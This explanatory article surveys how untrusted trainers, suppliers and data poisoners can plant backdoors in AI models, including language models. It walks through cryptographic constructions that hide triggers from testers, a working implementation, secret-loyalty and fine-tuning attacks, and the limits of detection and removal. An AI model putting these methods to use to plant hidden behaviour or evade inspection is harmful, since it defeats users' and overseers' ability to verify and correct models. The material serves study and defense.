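# Backdoors planted by untrusted trainers and suppliers of AI models, and what can still be verified

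## Who handles a model before it is used, and what a backdoor is

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. A language model has billions of them. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model gives useful output. A checkpoint is a file of the weights saved during training or at the end.

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately put into a model and that appears only under a condition they chose. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase in a prompt, a mark in a picture, or a sign that code belongs to a particular company. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect.

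*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier is a small model that takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount and answers "approve" or "reject". The company builds in a trigger, a pattern in the least significant digits of the application that forces an approval. It can then sell the pattern to people the bank would turn down, who change a few digits on the form and get the loan.

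The bank tests the classifier it bought on applications it has kept back, whose right answers it knows, and counts how often the classifier agrees. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one application in a billion, and the bank tests 10,000. The chance that any of them carries the trigger is about 1 in 100,000, and if one did, the bank would see a single wrong approval among the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Accuracy is an average over the applications that usually come in, so it barely reflects how the classifier treats applications with the trigger, which almost never come in unless someone who knows the trigger writes one.

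Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, and for some simple networks this holds even when the tester can read every weight. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk.

In this argument, the trainer is whoever controls the computation that produces the weights, and the proofs assume that the trainer is malicious. Most users of AI have never hired a company like the one in the example. They use a well-known developer's model or download one. So where do malicious trainers exist in practice, and what can a user still check when the trainer might be malicious?

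### From web page to user

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It is a convenient case because Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the models' development.

It begins with text. About 76% of the pretraining mix comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Another 14% is academic PDFs that Ai2's own crawler collected, and 7% is code from GitHub. Anyone who can put up a web page or a code repository can therefore offer text to the training run, with no access to Ai2 at all. Getting it accepted is another matter. Ai2's filters cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, and the removal of duplicates left 9.7 billion, so an attacker who posts the same page ten thousand times gains little. (A page that scores well with Ai2's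 quality classifier does better, since the final mix repeats the best text up to seven times.)

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this kind of data poisoning "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control which documents survive. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST. An attacker may be able to buy a domain on such a list and replace what it serves, instead of starting a new site.

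In pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of a document, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. For the 32-billion-weight model this took most of 47 days, for much of that time on 1,024 graphics processors, with crashes and restarts. A restart loads a checkpoint from storage, so anyone who can write to that storage can change the model without touching the data or the code. Whoever controls the training program has even more power, because they decide the order of the data, the rule for updating the weights and the source of the random numbers.

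A second stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of more carefully selected text, and a shorter third stage uses long documents. About 2% of the midtraining data is reasoning text generated by Alibaba's QwQ and Google's Gemini models, so the people who control those models also have a small influence on Olmo.

Fine-tuning then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Ai2 trains first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Most fine-tuning data in the industry is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect an attacker to need inside access at this stage. However, they note that where a company trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings, outsiders can influence the model by rating the wrong answers highly.

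Ai2 released the final weights together with intermediate checkpoints, data, code and logs. Open-weight developers usually release only the weights. Even Ai2's published data mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, so outsiders rely on Ai2's claim that they match.

The weights are distributed with other files, including a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and scripts that load the model into memory. Sometimes they also come with an adapter, a small set of extra weights applied on top of the original ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts all of these as places to attack. A malicious adapter can change what the model does even when the base weights are exactly as the developer published them.

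Someone then converts the model to run on ordinary hardware. LM Studio Community's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-GGUF*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers the smaller Olmo in a format called GGUF, in files ranging from 4.47 to 7.76 gigabytes. The smaller files use fewer bits for each weight. LM Studio Community is separate from Ai2, and because the compression changes the weights, a user cannot check such a file byte for byte against Ai2's original.

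The last step is hosting. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* (November 2026) describes how Nextcloud, a collaboration platform whose customers include Germany's federal government, bundles the 7-billion-weight model with its software. An organization's administrators run the model on their own machines, and staff use it in their mail and documents. Administrators can also choose another model. According to Nextcloud's *App* manual, they download a GGUF file, "e.g. from huggingface", copy it into a folder and restart. Anyone who controls the server, with or without authorization, can replace the model the same way, and an employee who asks for an email summary sees only the summary. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists the run-time environment and the hardware as targets separate from the model and its data.

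### Five attackers

The people on this path who could plant a backdoor differ mainly in how much of it they control.

- A malicious insider works for the developer and has legitimate access. The job sets the limits: someone who writes fine-tuning examples can slip in bad ones, while an engineer who launches training runs can alter the program itself. Banerjee and Aarne worry about junior engineers, who have their hands on the pipeline and attract little attention, and also about executives, who can often override security controls.
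- An intruder in the training infrastructure has broken in from outside. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest to try. The intruder can tamper with data or code on the spot, or train a poisoned copy elsewhere and put it in place of the real weights.
- The publisher of a third-party checkpoint uploads a model for others to build on, and needs no access to anyone's systems. In the scenario of *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), a publisher supplies weights along with the code that loads them. A company fine-tunes the model on private data and puts it online, and logic hidden in the code lets the publisher draw out the company's secrets by asking the model questions. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, a backdoor that lies inactive until the customer's own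 fine-tuning switches it on.
- An untrusted fine-tuner receives a sound model and hands back a changed one. The customer can keep the sound version as a trusted reference, something to compare the result with.
- The original developer controls the data, the program, the random numbers and the documents that describe them all. If the developer is dishonest, there may be no untampered version anywhere. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, discusses models that covertly serve one party, such as a state or an executive of the AI company. A secret loyalty of this kind may need no trigger.

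The five categories can overlap. If the chief executive orders the backdoor, it makes little difference whether we call the attacker an insider or the developer. Someone who only posts poisoned web pages belongs to none of the five, because the proofs assume an attacker who controls the training, and this person only influences it.

### What a tester can see and compute

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send it inputs and see its outputs. The Nextcloud employee has this access, as does a customer of a commercial chatbot. White-box access also lets someone read the weights and architecture, and anyone who downloads Olmo has it. Goldwasser and colleagues use the two terms to describe the access of whoever is looking for the backdoor, while Vassilev and colleagues use them to describe how much an attacker knows. This difference often confuses readers who compare papers.

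A tester's computing power matters as much as their access, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible loan application. The proofs apply to efficient tests, whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the model. They also rely on a hardness assumption, the unproved but widely held belief that no efficient method solves a certain mathematical problem.

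One such problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points. The grid has hundreds of dimensions and is described by a set of long, slanting arrows between its points. The task is to find a much shorter arrow that also joins two of the points. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the known methods take impossibly long. A proof of undetectability shows that anyone who had an efficient test for the backdoor could turn it into an efficient method for the lattice problem. The proof therefore guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable only if no such method exists.

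Digital signatures rest on similar assumptions. A signer creates two keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer can use the secret key to compute a signature, which is a string of digits, for any message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. Someone without the secret key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing.

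A developer can sign a checkpoint so that the customer will notice if somebody swapped the file on the way. A malicious trainer can also use signatures to build a backdoor. The bank's classifier could contain a signature check and approve every application whose last digits are a valid signature on the rest. Only the trainer can compute the right digits for each application, so an applicant who buys them once cannot resell them for use on a different application.

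### Four separate tasks

People who talk about "finding" a backdoor may mean any of four things:

1. detecting that the model has one;
2. making it fire, that is, producing an input that sets it off;
3. reconstructing the trigger, the general condition behind such inputs;
4. removing it.

Succeeding at one does not mean succeeding at the others. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the classifier's signature check from someone who reads the weights, so a careful reader might well detect it. That reader still could not produce an application that sets it off. Conversely, a user can set off a backdoor by accident and get a bizarre answer without learning what condition triggered it.

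Researchers report very different results for the separate tasks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several. A Microsoft scanner that reconstructs triggers flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones when the backdoor always produced the same output. When the planted behavior was insecure code, which varies from case to case, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The review also covers probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In controlled experiments, they detected almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, and some did so without any information about the trigger. But such a probe can't detect the backdoor until someone supplies the trigger.

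Removal has an exact definition in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). Write $x$ for a prompt, $\tau(x)$ for the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the backdoored model with weights $\theta$ gives to its possible answers. The defender looks for new weights $\theta'$ such that

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_\theta(\cdot \mid x).$$

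The repaired model should answer a triggered prompt as if the trigger were not there, and answer ordinary prompts as it did before. This defender already knows the trigger, so the first three tasks are already done. The defender in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has white-box access and perhaps a few clean examples, but does not know the trigger or the planted behavior, and must first detect triggered inputs as they arrive.

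A defender can sometimes disable a backdoor without learning whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the model's answers. This disables any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. The method fails against a trainer who knows how much noise to expect and designs a larger trigger, and adding more noise makes the answers to ordinary inputs worse.

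## The first proofs that a trainer can hide a backdoor

Before 2022, researchers tended to call a backdoor undetectable when it got past the detectors they had tried, and another group would then build a better detector. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir wanted a firmer standard, so they wrote a cryptographic definition of undetectability and built backdoors that satisfy it.

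### What counts as undetectable

The definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest one, which the customer asked for. It takes labeled examples and returns a classifier $h$ that answers +1 or −1, say "approve" or "reject". Backdoor is the malicious trainer's substitute. It takes the same examples and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret, the backdoor key $bk$. The trainer, or anyone who has bought the key, runs Activate later. Activate takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a nearby input $x'$ such that

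$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The number $\gamma$ limits how far Activate may move the input. In the bank example, $x$ is an application that the classifier would reject, and $x'$ is the same application with a few digits changed.

Now give a classifier to a tester $A$, who answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "honest". The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester answers 1 almost equally often in both cases:

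$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1] - \Pr[A(h)=1]\right| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

Here $n$ is the security parameter, which works roughly like the length of a cryptographic key. The right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or the inverse of any other fixed power of $n$.

The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on which kind of access the tester has.

The definition refers to a particular Train, so the same backdoor can be undetectable under one training method and obvious under another. It also relies on honest training being random. If Train always turned the same data into the same weights, a customer with the data could rerun it and compare. The definition doesn't need a separate accuracy requirement, because if Backdoor's classifiers were noticeably less accurate than Train's, a customer could detect them by measuring accuracy.

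A trainer who sells activated inputs also has to worry that buyers will work out how to make their own. Goldwasser and colleagues define a non-replicable backdoor, which prevents this, by comparing two attackers who both have the model. One of them can also send any inputs to Activate and get the activated versions back. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access makes that attacker at most negligibly better than the other at producing a new pair of close inputs with opposite answers.

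The definition has to be a comparison because even classifiers without a backdoor have adversarial examples, which are inputs that get a different answer after a small, well-chosen change. A rule that the attacker must find no such inputs might be impossible to satisfy.

### A backdoor made from a signature check

The paper's first construction works on any classifier and starts from a simple version without cryptography. In the simple version, the trainer divides the numbers in the input into groups and picks a secret bit for each group. A small extra circuit counts the non-negative numbers in each group and fires if the count is odd in every group whose bit is 1 and even in every group whose bit is 0. With 40 groups, an input has about one chance in a trillion of setting it off by accident. Someone who knows the bits can set it off by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. But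 anyone who reads the circuit, or collects enough inputs that set it off, can work out the bits.

A digital signature solves the copying problem. The trainer reads each input as three parts $(w, y, \sigma)$, where $w$ is most of the application, $y$ is a single bit that encodes the answer the trainer wants, and $\sigma$ is the place for a signature. The secret signing key serves as the backdoor key. The public key goes into the classifier:

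$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Activate leaves $w$ alone, sets $y$, and fills in the signature.

As a toy example, suppose an application is four digits long. The first digit is a credit score, the second is $y$, and the last two are $\sigma$. The honest classifier rejects every score below 5. The signature scheme is a small version of RSA. The signer raises the message to the seventh power and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, dividing by 33, and seeing whether the remainder is the message. The exponent 7 is secret, while 3 and 33 are public.

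An applicant with a score of 3 submits 3108. The message is 31 and the signature is 08. Since $8^3 = 512$ leaves a remainder of 17 rather than 31, the check fails, and the honest classifier rejects the application. The trainer changes the number to 3024. The message is then 30, and $24^3 = 13{,}824$ leaves a remainder of 30. The check passes, $y$ is 0, and the classifier approves the application. An applicant with a score of 2 can't reuse the signature 24, because the message would be 20, whose signature is 26.

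Numbers this small give no protection, because anyone could try all hundred endings. Real signatures are hundreds of digits long, so the input must be long enough to hold one. A photograph has plenty of room, but a short loan form has hardly any. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the construction to image classifiers and also uses it as a watermark that lets owners prove a model is theirs.

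The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An efficient tester without the secret key can't produce one, so both classifiers give the same answer on every input the tester tries. Even a tester who reads the weights can't find an input on which they differ. The construction is also non-replicable, because a new activated input would contain a forged signature. These results assume only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

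Someone who reads the weights can still find the backdoor. Neural networks can imitate any logic circuit, so the trainer can build the signature check from ordinary network parts. But the check remains a separate component beside the classifier, with a switch at the end that selects between their outputs, and honest training would not produce that structure. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a lattice-based check that fits into four layers and looks more like a normal network, but they could not prove that someone reading the weights carefully would miss it.

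### Changing only the random coins

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, the authors turned to a simpler kind of network, built from random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer, and nobody trains that layer. The trainer draws $m$ random vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$, whose coordinates follow the standard bell curve (the Gaussian distribution), and a random shift $b_i$ for each. The features of an input $x$ are

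$$\phi_i(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big),$$

where $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding up the results. Training on the data sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the classifier answers with the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$.

The malicious trainer picks a secret vector $bk$ first, and then draws the $g_i$ so that every $\langle g_i, bk\rangle$ lands very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5. To activate an input, add the key: $x' = x + bk$. This turns the angle inside each cosine by some number of full turns plus a half turn, and a half turn reverses a cosine's sign. If $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ was 0.1, the feature was $\cos 36° = 0.81$. Adding 3.5 makes it $\cos 1296° = -0.81$. All the features change sign together, so the weighted sum does too, whatever output weights the training found. (The half-integers are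 only approximate, so the proof assumes that the sum is never extremely close to zero.)

The customer can't see this in the vectors without knowing the key. The vectors bunch into evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key, so the distribution is nicknamed "Gaussian pancakes", but they follow the usual bell curve along any direction at right angles to it. In hundreds of dimensions there are far too many directions to try one by one, and there is evidence that the standard statistical shortcuts also fail.

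The formal argument uses a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna and colleagues introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs $(v, z)$, where $v$ is a random Gaussian vector. Either each $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with $v$, or

$$z = \gamma\langle v, s\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

with a fixed secret direction $s$, a scale factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the limit on Activate) and a small random error $e$. "Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to decide which kind of pairs these are. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for hard lattice problems. If the trainer keeps only those $v$ whose $z$ lands near ½, the result is the layered vectors that the backdoor needs.

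Suppose someone had an efficient test for backdoored networks. Given vectors of unknown origin, they could run the rest of the training on them, apply the test to the finished network, and learn whether the vectors were layered, which would solve CLWE. This works because Train and Backdoor are the same program except for the source of the $g_i$.

The trainer has therefore run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, and tampered only with the random numbers the program uses. Publishing these numbers afterwards doesn't help the customer, because they are already visible in the first layer and look random. A customer who demands cryptographic proof that the right program ran would also need to control the random numbers.

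This key is easy to steal, which is a drawback for the trainer. An applicant who has both the original and activated versions of their application can subtract one from the other to get the key, which works on everyone else's application too. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

A second white-box construction uses ReLU features, which replace the cosine with $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$. The network approves an input if the average of its features is above a threshold. The trainer draws the $g_i$ from a bell curve that is slightly too wide in one secret direction, which involves only a few coordinates. Activate moves the input along that direction, which spreads the features out more and raises their average past the threshold. This version can only change "reject" to "approve".

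A bell curve with standard deviation $s$ has a positive part that averages about $0.40s$, so an input of length 1 gives an average of 0.40. Suppose the trainer has doubled the variance in the secret direction, and that this direction is at right angles to the input. Adding a vector of length 2 along it raises the average to about 1.20. Adding a vector of length 2 in some other direction at right angles to the input raises it to 0.89, because longer inputs give larger features in any network of this kind. The key therefore gives its holder only a modest advantage over other people.

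Finding the secret direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for directions that involve few coordinates and along which the data vary most. The proof relies on the planted clique conjecture, which concerns a large group in which each pair of people know each other with probability one half. Someone then secretly picks a small subset and makes all its members acquainted. According to the conjecture, no efficient method can detect this if the subset is much smaller than the square root of the group's size.

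*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that both white-box constructions cover only networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, which the tampered weights can be made to match. The weights of an already trained model follow no such known distribution, and extending the proofs to deeper networks took further work.

### The Fourier-feature backdoor in working code

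The 2022 paper contains no code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), from Old Dominion University and the Laboratory for Advanced Cybersecurity Research, wrote an implementation using only two standard Python libraries for numerical work. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes a network with 64 input numbers and 1,200 features, and a key that changes ten of the inputs. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time, and a clean one 68.4%.

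Adding the key changed the classifier's answer on 86.9% of inputs, although the theorem guarantees a change every time. The key failed on the rest because the program used the loosest tolerance that the construction seemed to allow. Each $\langle g_i, bk\rangle$ only had to come within 0.1 of a half-integer, and across 1,200 features the errors could outweigh the sum. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 made the key work on 99.8% of inputs, or 99.9% with a more exact way of drawing the vectors.

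Collins and colleagues then compared backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs. None found a significant difference, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the team didn't adequately check that the tests could have found one. Their check was to run the tests on two clean models, where they again saw no difference. That only shows that the tests don't raise false alarms. A better check would have been to plant a cruder backdoor and see whether the tests caught it.

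The networks were also small, with at most 128 inputs, and the team doesn't claim that CLWE is hard at that size. They didn't try a tester who chooses each question based on the earlier answers. They also mention that if the bank keeps its old applications, the same change will keep appearing in them, which is a risk for the attacker that the theorem doesn't cover.

What the experiment does establish is that the construction works as described and that building it takes no special cryptographic tools.

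### Is the key worth having?

As a control, Collins and colleagues added a random fake key in place of the real one, and the answer changed on 48.9% of inputs. They read this as a sign that the backdoor responds only to its own key. But it also means that a rejected applicant who knows nothing about the backdoor might get an approval after trying two or three random changes of this kind. Presumably a shift of this size changes each cosine by an unpredictable amount, which makes either answer about equally likely.

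Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a more general objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, which is that the 2022 paper did not examine how well an attacker could do without the key. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples that the key provides with the best ones that an efficient attacker can find without it. A strength above 1 means the key gives its holder extra power. The CLWE construction has a strength below 1, so someone without the key can find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

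The objection doesn't affect the proof of undetectability. If the attack worked on backdoored networks but failed on honest ones, running it would be an efficient test for the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. So the attack must also work on honestly trained networks of this type, which means the bank's classifier is easy to fool no matter who trained it.

This also weakens one of Goldwasser and colleagues' conclusions. They argued that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying any classifier as robust, meaning free of adversarial examples. Even if a training method always produced robust classifiers, no efficient test could distinguish one of them from a backdoored copy in which every input has an adversarial example. The argument is sound, but it requires a training method that produces robust classifiers when used honestly, and random Fourier features don't seem to do that.

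The signature construction can be added to any classifier, including a robust one, and only the key holder can then find an input that the backdoor affects. But the backdoor can't be hidden from someone who reads the weights.

### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't find a backdoor might still hope to remove it by training the model a little further on clean data. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. This doesn't alter a typical signature check. The customer's data contain no valid signatures, so the check stays off for every example, even if its weights change slightly. Because such changes don't affect the error, gradient descent leaves those weights as they are, though it can still adjust the rest of the classifier.

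Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can make any network immune to gradient descent. The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and has them vote. Changing a single weight can affect at most one copy, and the other two outvote it, so the output stays the same. Gradient descent measures the effect of changing each weight separately, so every gradient is zero and no weight moves. This is a poor disguise, because a customer who fine-tunes the model will get suspicious when no weight moves, and three identical copies are easy to spot. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the random-feature backdoors survive further training, and Collins and colleagues didn't test it.

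The paper's other defense, averaging the answers over noisy copies of the input, comes with a guarantee. Let $h_\sigma(x)$ be the average answer when the noise has size $\sigma$, and let the answers lie on a scale from −1 to 1. Then

$$|h_\sigma(x) - h_\sigma(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x - x'\|.$$

With $\sigma = 10$, a trigger that moves the input by a distance of 0.5 can change the answer by at most 0.19. This holds for every model, however malicious its trainer. But if the trigger moves the input by 10, the bound is 3.8, which is more than the whole scale, so the guarantee is useless. The customer therefore has to know in advance roughly how large the trigger can be. A trainer who plans a bigger trigger can also add an error-correcting code so that the trigger's signature survives the noise.

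Smoothing also raises the average error by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of values in each input and $L$ measures how sharply the true answer changes from one input to the next. The customer can't be sure of $L$, but can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the input, but by the paper's bound, getting within 0.1 of the true average with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 runs for each input, and getting within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

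Averaging over nearby inputs can also fail because a trainer can corrupt all the answers around a chosen input without visibly lowering overall accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model on inputs that are usually far away. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the input. Their method picks two random points on a line with the suspect input, gets the model's answers there, and extends the line to estimate the answer at the suspect input. It repeats this many times and takes the median. Most of the model's answers are good because each point on its own is uniformly random, and the customer has already checked that the model is accurate on random inputs. The method assumes nothing else about the model, but it makes a strong assumption about the task, which is that the true answers follow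 a linear function, a polynomial or some other simple mathematical form. In the basic linear version, any error also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

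## Later proofs for deep networks and language models

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover only networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Later researchers extended them to deep networks and, with a large qualification, to language models. Each result depends on its definition of an honest model, and these definitions differ considerably.

### Cryptography built into the weights

Someone who can only query the model cannot detect the 2022 signature check, but a careful reader of the weights might find it. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a cryptographic backdoor from such a reader. An obfuscator scrambles a logic circuit without changing the function it computes. If two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient test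 can tell which one a scrambled circuit came from.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) outlines the steps for planting a backdoor. The trainer converts a neural network into a logic circuit, adds the backdoor using obfuscation and other cryptographic tools, and converts the result back into a network. The clean and backdoored circuits give different outputs on triggered inputs, so obfuscation alone isn't enough. The other tools have to keep testers from finding any such input.

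The proof covers a class of neural networks and language models, and the assumptions behind obfuscation are well founded. However, Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in the comparison must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary training doesn't produce. A customer who ordered an ordinary language model would therefore have good reason to reject one containing such circuits, even without knowing whether it has a backdoor. Obfuscation is also currently far too inefficient for practical use.

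In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) write a cryptographic function as a program and compile it, without any training, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient attacker can find an input that triggers the resulting backdoor, even after reading every weight. This claim concerns only which inputs someone can find, so it doesn't require an honest model for comparison.

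But the construction doesn't hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. As with the 2022 signature check, that person may recognize the compiled circuit but can't activate the backdoor.

### A theorem for deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a white-box result for deep networks that contain no obfuscated circuits. The network must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of random Gaussian numbers, which compresses $n$ input numbers into a much smaller number $m$. Training never changes this matrix.
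- The remaining layers, taken together, roughly preserve distances. Points that are close together when they enter these layers stay close, and points that are far apart stay far apart. (The technical term is bi-Lipschitz.)
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255.

Random compression of this kind approximately preserves the distances between data points, so it has honest uses. The second constraint excludes more models. It allows only the first layer to compress its input, because compression sends some distinct points to the same place. A classifier that ends in ten classes would normally have to compress again later, as would the bank's approve-or-reject classifier, so the theorem would normally not cover either. It suits embedding models, which turn each input into a long list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists.

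The malicious trainer first picks a key $z$, a random list of $n$ entries that are each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws each row of $A$ from the usual bell curve, but under the condition that its product with $z$ is almost zero. To activate an input, add the key: $x' = x + z$. Then

$$Ax' = Ax + Az \approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers as before, and the output hardly moves.

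Suppose a network has four inputs, a single row of weights $(0.7,\ 1.2,\ -0.9,\ -0.4)$, and the key $(1, -1, -1, 1)$. The row times the key is $0.7 - 1.2 + 0.9 - 0.4 = 0$. The input $(3, 5, 2, 7)$ gives $2.1 + 6.0 - 1.8 - 2.8 = 3.5$. Adding the key changes all four numbers, to $(4, 4, 1, 8)$, but the result is still $2.8 + 4.8 - 0.9 - 3.2 = 3.5$, so the network's output is the same for both inputs.

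This is an invariance-based adversarial example, in which a large change to the input produces an unusually small change in the output. With the 2022 backdoors, by contrast, a small change to the input flips the answer. The new kind of key could help someone deceive a system that compares embeddings to decide whether two inputs match. It doesn't let anyone turn "reject" into "approve", and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could gain stronger control.

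The backdoor is hard to detect because honest matrices almost always have such keys too. There are $2^n$ possible lists of signs, and by chance a few of them make the entries in every row nearly cancel. Finding one is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems. The trainer avoids the search by choosing the key first and building the matrix around it.

This procedure slightly favors matrices with more keys. The probability that the trainer produces a matrix $A$, divided by the probability that an honest trainer does, is proportional to $N(A)$, the number of keys that $A$ has. If every matrix had the same number of keys, the honest and tampered matrices would have the same distribution. Most of the proof shows that $N(A)$ varies little from one matrix to another.

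### The guarantee in numbers

The theorem has two parts. One bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest difference that any test can show between them in how often it answers "backdoored". The other gives the backdoor's strength, which here measures how much closer together the key brings the outputs for two different inputs than an efficient attacker can without it:

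$$\text{distance} = \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right), \qquad \text{strength} \ge \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}\right).$$

The number $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances, and the tildes mean that the formulas leave out logarithmic factors.

Suppose the network takes $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ numbers and compresses them to $m = 10{,}000$. Then $m/n$ is 0.01 and the distance is about 0.1. The strength is $2^{100}$, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, divided by $\sqrt{nm} = 10^5$, or about $10^{25}$ before the logarithmic factors and $\beta$ are included.

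The factor $\beta$ can be very large. These networks use leaky ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, commonly 0.01. In the worst case, each layer contributes a factor of 100 to $\beta$, so twelve layers would cut the guaranteed strength from $10^{25}$ to about 10, and a thirteenth would take it below 1. Stronger compression makes up for this loss. With $m = 1{,}000$, the strength before dividing by $\beta$ is about $10^{296}$.

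If a tester receives one network that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, a distance of 0.1 means the best possible test classifies it correctly 55% of the time. This backdoor wouldn't count as undetectable under the 2022 definition, because $\sqrt{m/n}$ shrinks too slowly as $n$ grows. Reducing the distance from 0.1 to 0.001 with the same $m$ would require a network with ten billion inputs.

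Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a simple test that achieves a difference of this order. The tester adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. In the example, the total averages 10 billion for an honest network and 10,000 less for a backdoored one, because each row of the backdoored network has lost almost all of its component along the key. Chance alone moves the total by about 141,000 in either direction, so the tester guesses right only about 51.4% of the time. But given 1,000 such networks from one trainer, either all honest or all backdoored, the tester would be right about 87% of the time using the same test.

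This bound is weaker, but the hiding no longer relies on any hardness assumption. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can't do better than the distance in the theorem allows. The assumption matters only for the key's value. If someone found a fast method for lattice problems, others might be able to make the same adversarial examples without the key, but they still couldn't reliably tell who had tampered with a network.

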